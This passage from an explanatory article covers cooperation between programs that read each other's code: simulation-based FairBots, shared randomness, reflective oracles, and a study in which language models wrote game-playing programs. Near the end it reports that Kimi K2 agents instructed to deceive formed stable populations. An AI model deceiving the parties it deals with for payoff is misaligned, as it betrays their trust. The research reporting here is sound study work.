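Agents can also avoid proofs by simulating each other. Oesterheld's ε-grounded Fair Bot cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) uses an ε of 1% as an example. When two of these programs meet, each starts a chain of simulations averaging 100 programs, including itself. The last program in the chain cooperates and the others copy it, so both players always cooperate.

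This immediate cooperation replaces the proof that the opponent cooperates. However, the program also cooperates with an unconditional defector 1% of the time, so it gets 0.99 on average against one, while FairBot gets 1. A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes the chain longer.

In return, the program can play against opponents that it can run but not analyse. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove what a large neural network will do. Simulation also treats two programs alike if they behave alike. Critch and colleagues reply that proofs can be faster than simulations, since a single proof about a loop can replace running many iterations of it.

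The original method doesn't extend easily to three players. If each program stops with probability 1% and otherwise runs both of the others, it starts 1.98 new simulations on average, so the number of simulations tends to grow and the programs may never finish.

Simulating only one randomly chosen opponent ensures that the programs finish, but it can hide who defected first. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everyone 3, or defect, which gives only the defector 8. Player 1 can take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. If both cooperate and player 1 takes nothing, all three get 6. If player 2 alone defects, it gets 11, or 8 if player 1 punishes it. Player 2 gets less than 6 only if player 3 also defects and player 1 punishes player 2, which leaves it with 5. But if player 1 simulates only player 2 and sees it defect, player 1 cannot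 tell whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, the program acts immediately. Otherwise it runs all the programs, itself included, on copies of the sequence with one or more numbers removed from the start. Each simulation therefore has a lower count, so they all stop. The results form a history like that of a repeated game, from which the program can tell which one defected first.

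With this shared randomness, the programs can reach any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the minimum the other players could force on them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that minimum is 1. In one equilibrium, both players get 3. In another, the programs choose at random between mutual cooperation and an outcome in which only the second player cooperates, so the first player gets 4 on average and the second gets 1.5. Simulation therefore makes cooperation possible, but the designers still have to agree on an equilibrium.

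If each program has only its own random numbers, simulation can reach fewer outcomes. It still gives more equilibria than the original ε-grounded programs do, including cooperation in the three-player example. But Cooper and colleagues proved that simulation without shared randomness cannot reach every outcome that programs can reach by comparing their texts. Exactly which outcomes it can reach remains open.

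### Reflective oracles

A reflective oracle answers questions about what programs do, including programs that consult it. Given a number p and a program that outputs 0 or 1, it answers "yes" if the probability of a 1 is greater than p and "no" if it is less. If the probability equals p, it may answer at random.

This freedom removes the contradiction that arose when Contrary consulted a truth oracle. Suppose Contrary asks whether it cooperates with probability above 1/2, then defects if the answer is "yes" and cooperates if it is "no". If the oracle answers "yes" half the time, Contrary cooperates with probability exactly 1/2, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random. Consistent answers exist for all such programs together, by a fixed-point argument like the one that proves Nash equilibria exist.

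No program can be a reflective oracle for every program. If one could, another program could calculate the probability of a "yes" to a question about itself closely enough to establish that it is above 1/3 or that it is below 2/3. In the first case it outputs 0, so the oracle should always answer "no". In the second it outputs 1, so the oracle should always answer "yes". Either way, the calculated probability was wrong. The problem is easier for a finite set of programs and questions, because finding consistent answers is similar to finding a Nash equilibrium.

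An agent can ask a reflective oracle which of its two actions has the higher expected payoff, given what the other players do. If the payoffs are equal, the oracle may choose at random. Each agent then plays a best response to the others, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents defect, even if they are exact copies, because each compares its own actions while holding the other agent's action fixed.

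In Chicken, the oracle has to randomise for two copies that send it the same query. With the earlier payoffs, if the other driver swerves with probability q, swerving yields 1 + 2q on average and driving straight yields 5q. These are equal when q is 1/3, so each copy swerves a third of the time and gets 5/3 on average. Two of Slepnev's agents that ran their checks in the same order always swerved and got 3 each.

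We can make the copies cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma by changing the comparison. Suppose an agent compares what would happen if the oracle always answered "yes" to the agent's question with what would happen if the oracle always answered "no". A copy asks the same question, so the copy's action changes too, and the agent cooperates. The agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem for the same reason.

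But this fails if the other player asks an equivalent question in different words. The agent changes only the answer to its own question, so it treats the other player's action as fixed. Ideally, the oracle's other answers would change to match, but the changed answer may not belong to any consistent set of answers. For example, no reflective oracle can answer "no" when asked whether a program that always outputs 1 probably outputs 1. Cooperation then depends on the wording of a question, much as CliqueBot's cooperation depended on the text of a program.

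### Programs that see only part of the code, and programs written by language models

All these methods assume that each program can read the other's full code. Duclaux and colleagues studied what happens if a program gets only a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be. They proved that if both players can always change their program's action without changing what the opponent sees, the only possible outcomes are the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection. In their simulations, more transparency led to more cooperation, both in the available equilibria and in populations where successful programs became more common.

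Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can understand and write such code. They first gave models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right in 88% of cases with comments removed and class names replaced, and in 84.2% with all names scrambled. Models have improved since, but this task is also easier than predicting FairBot, because the opponent makes no predictions. Predictions that are wrong in one case out of eight also lack the guarantee that makes FairBot safe.

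In a second experiment, two agents based on the language model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Before each of ten stages, each agent saw its opponent's previous program and the results so far, and could rewrite its own program. At each stage, the programs played ten rounds and could read each other's current code. Agents were told to maximise their payoff, to do so without deception, or to use deception where it helped. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran each pairing ten times.

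The programs relied most on reading the opponent's code in the first stage, and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler, and many ended up as variants of Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. The agents still reacted to each other, mostly by rewriting their programs between stages. When the researchers used the average payoffs to simulate evolution, populations of non-deceptive agents and of deceptive agents were both stable. In a second game, in which players collect coins on a grid, agents told only to maximise their payoff took over the population.

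This is weak evidence about cooperation through proofs. In a ten-round game, a program can reward and punish its opponent's past moves, which is impossible in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also did not use formal verification, so no program had to base its cooperation on a proof.
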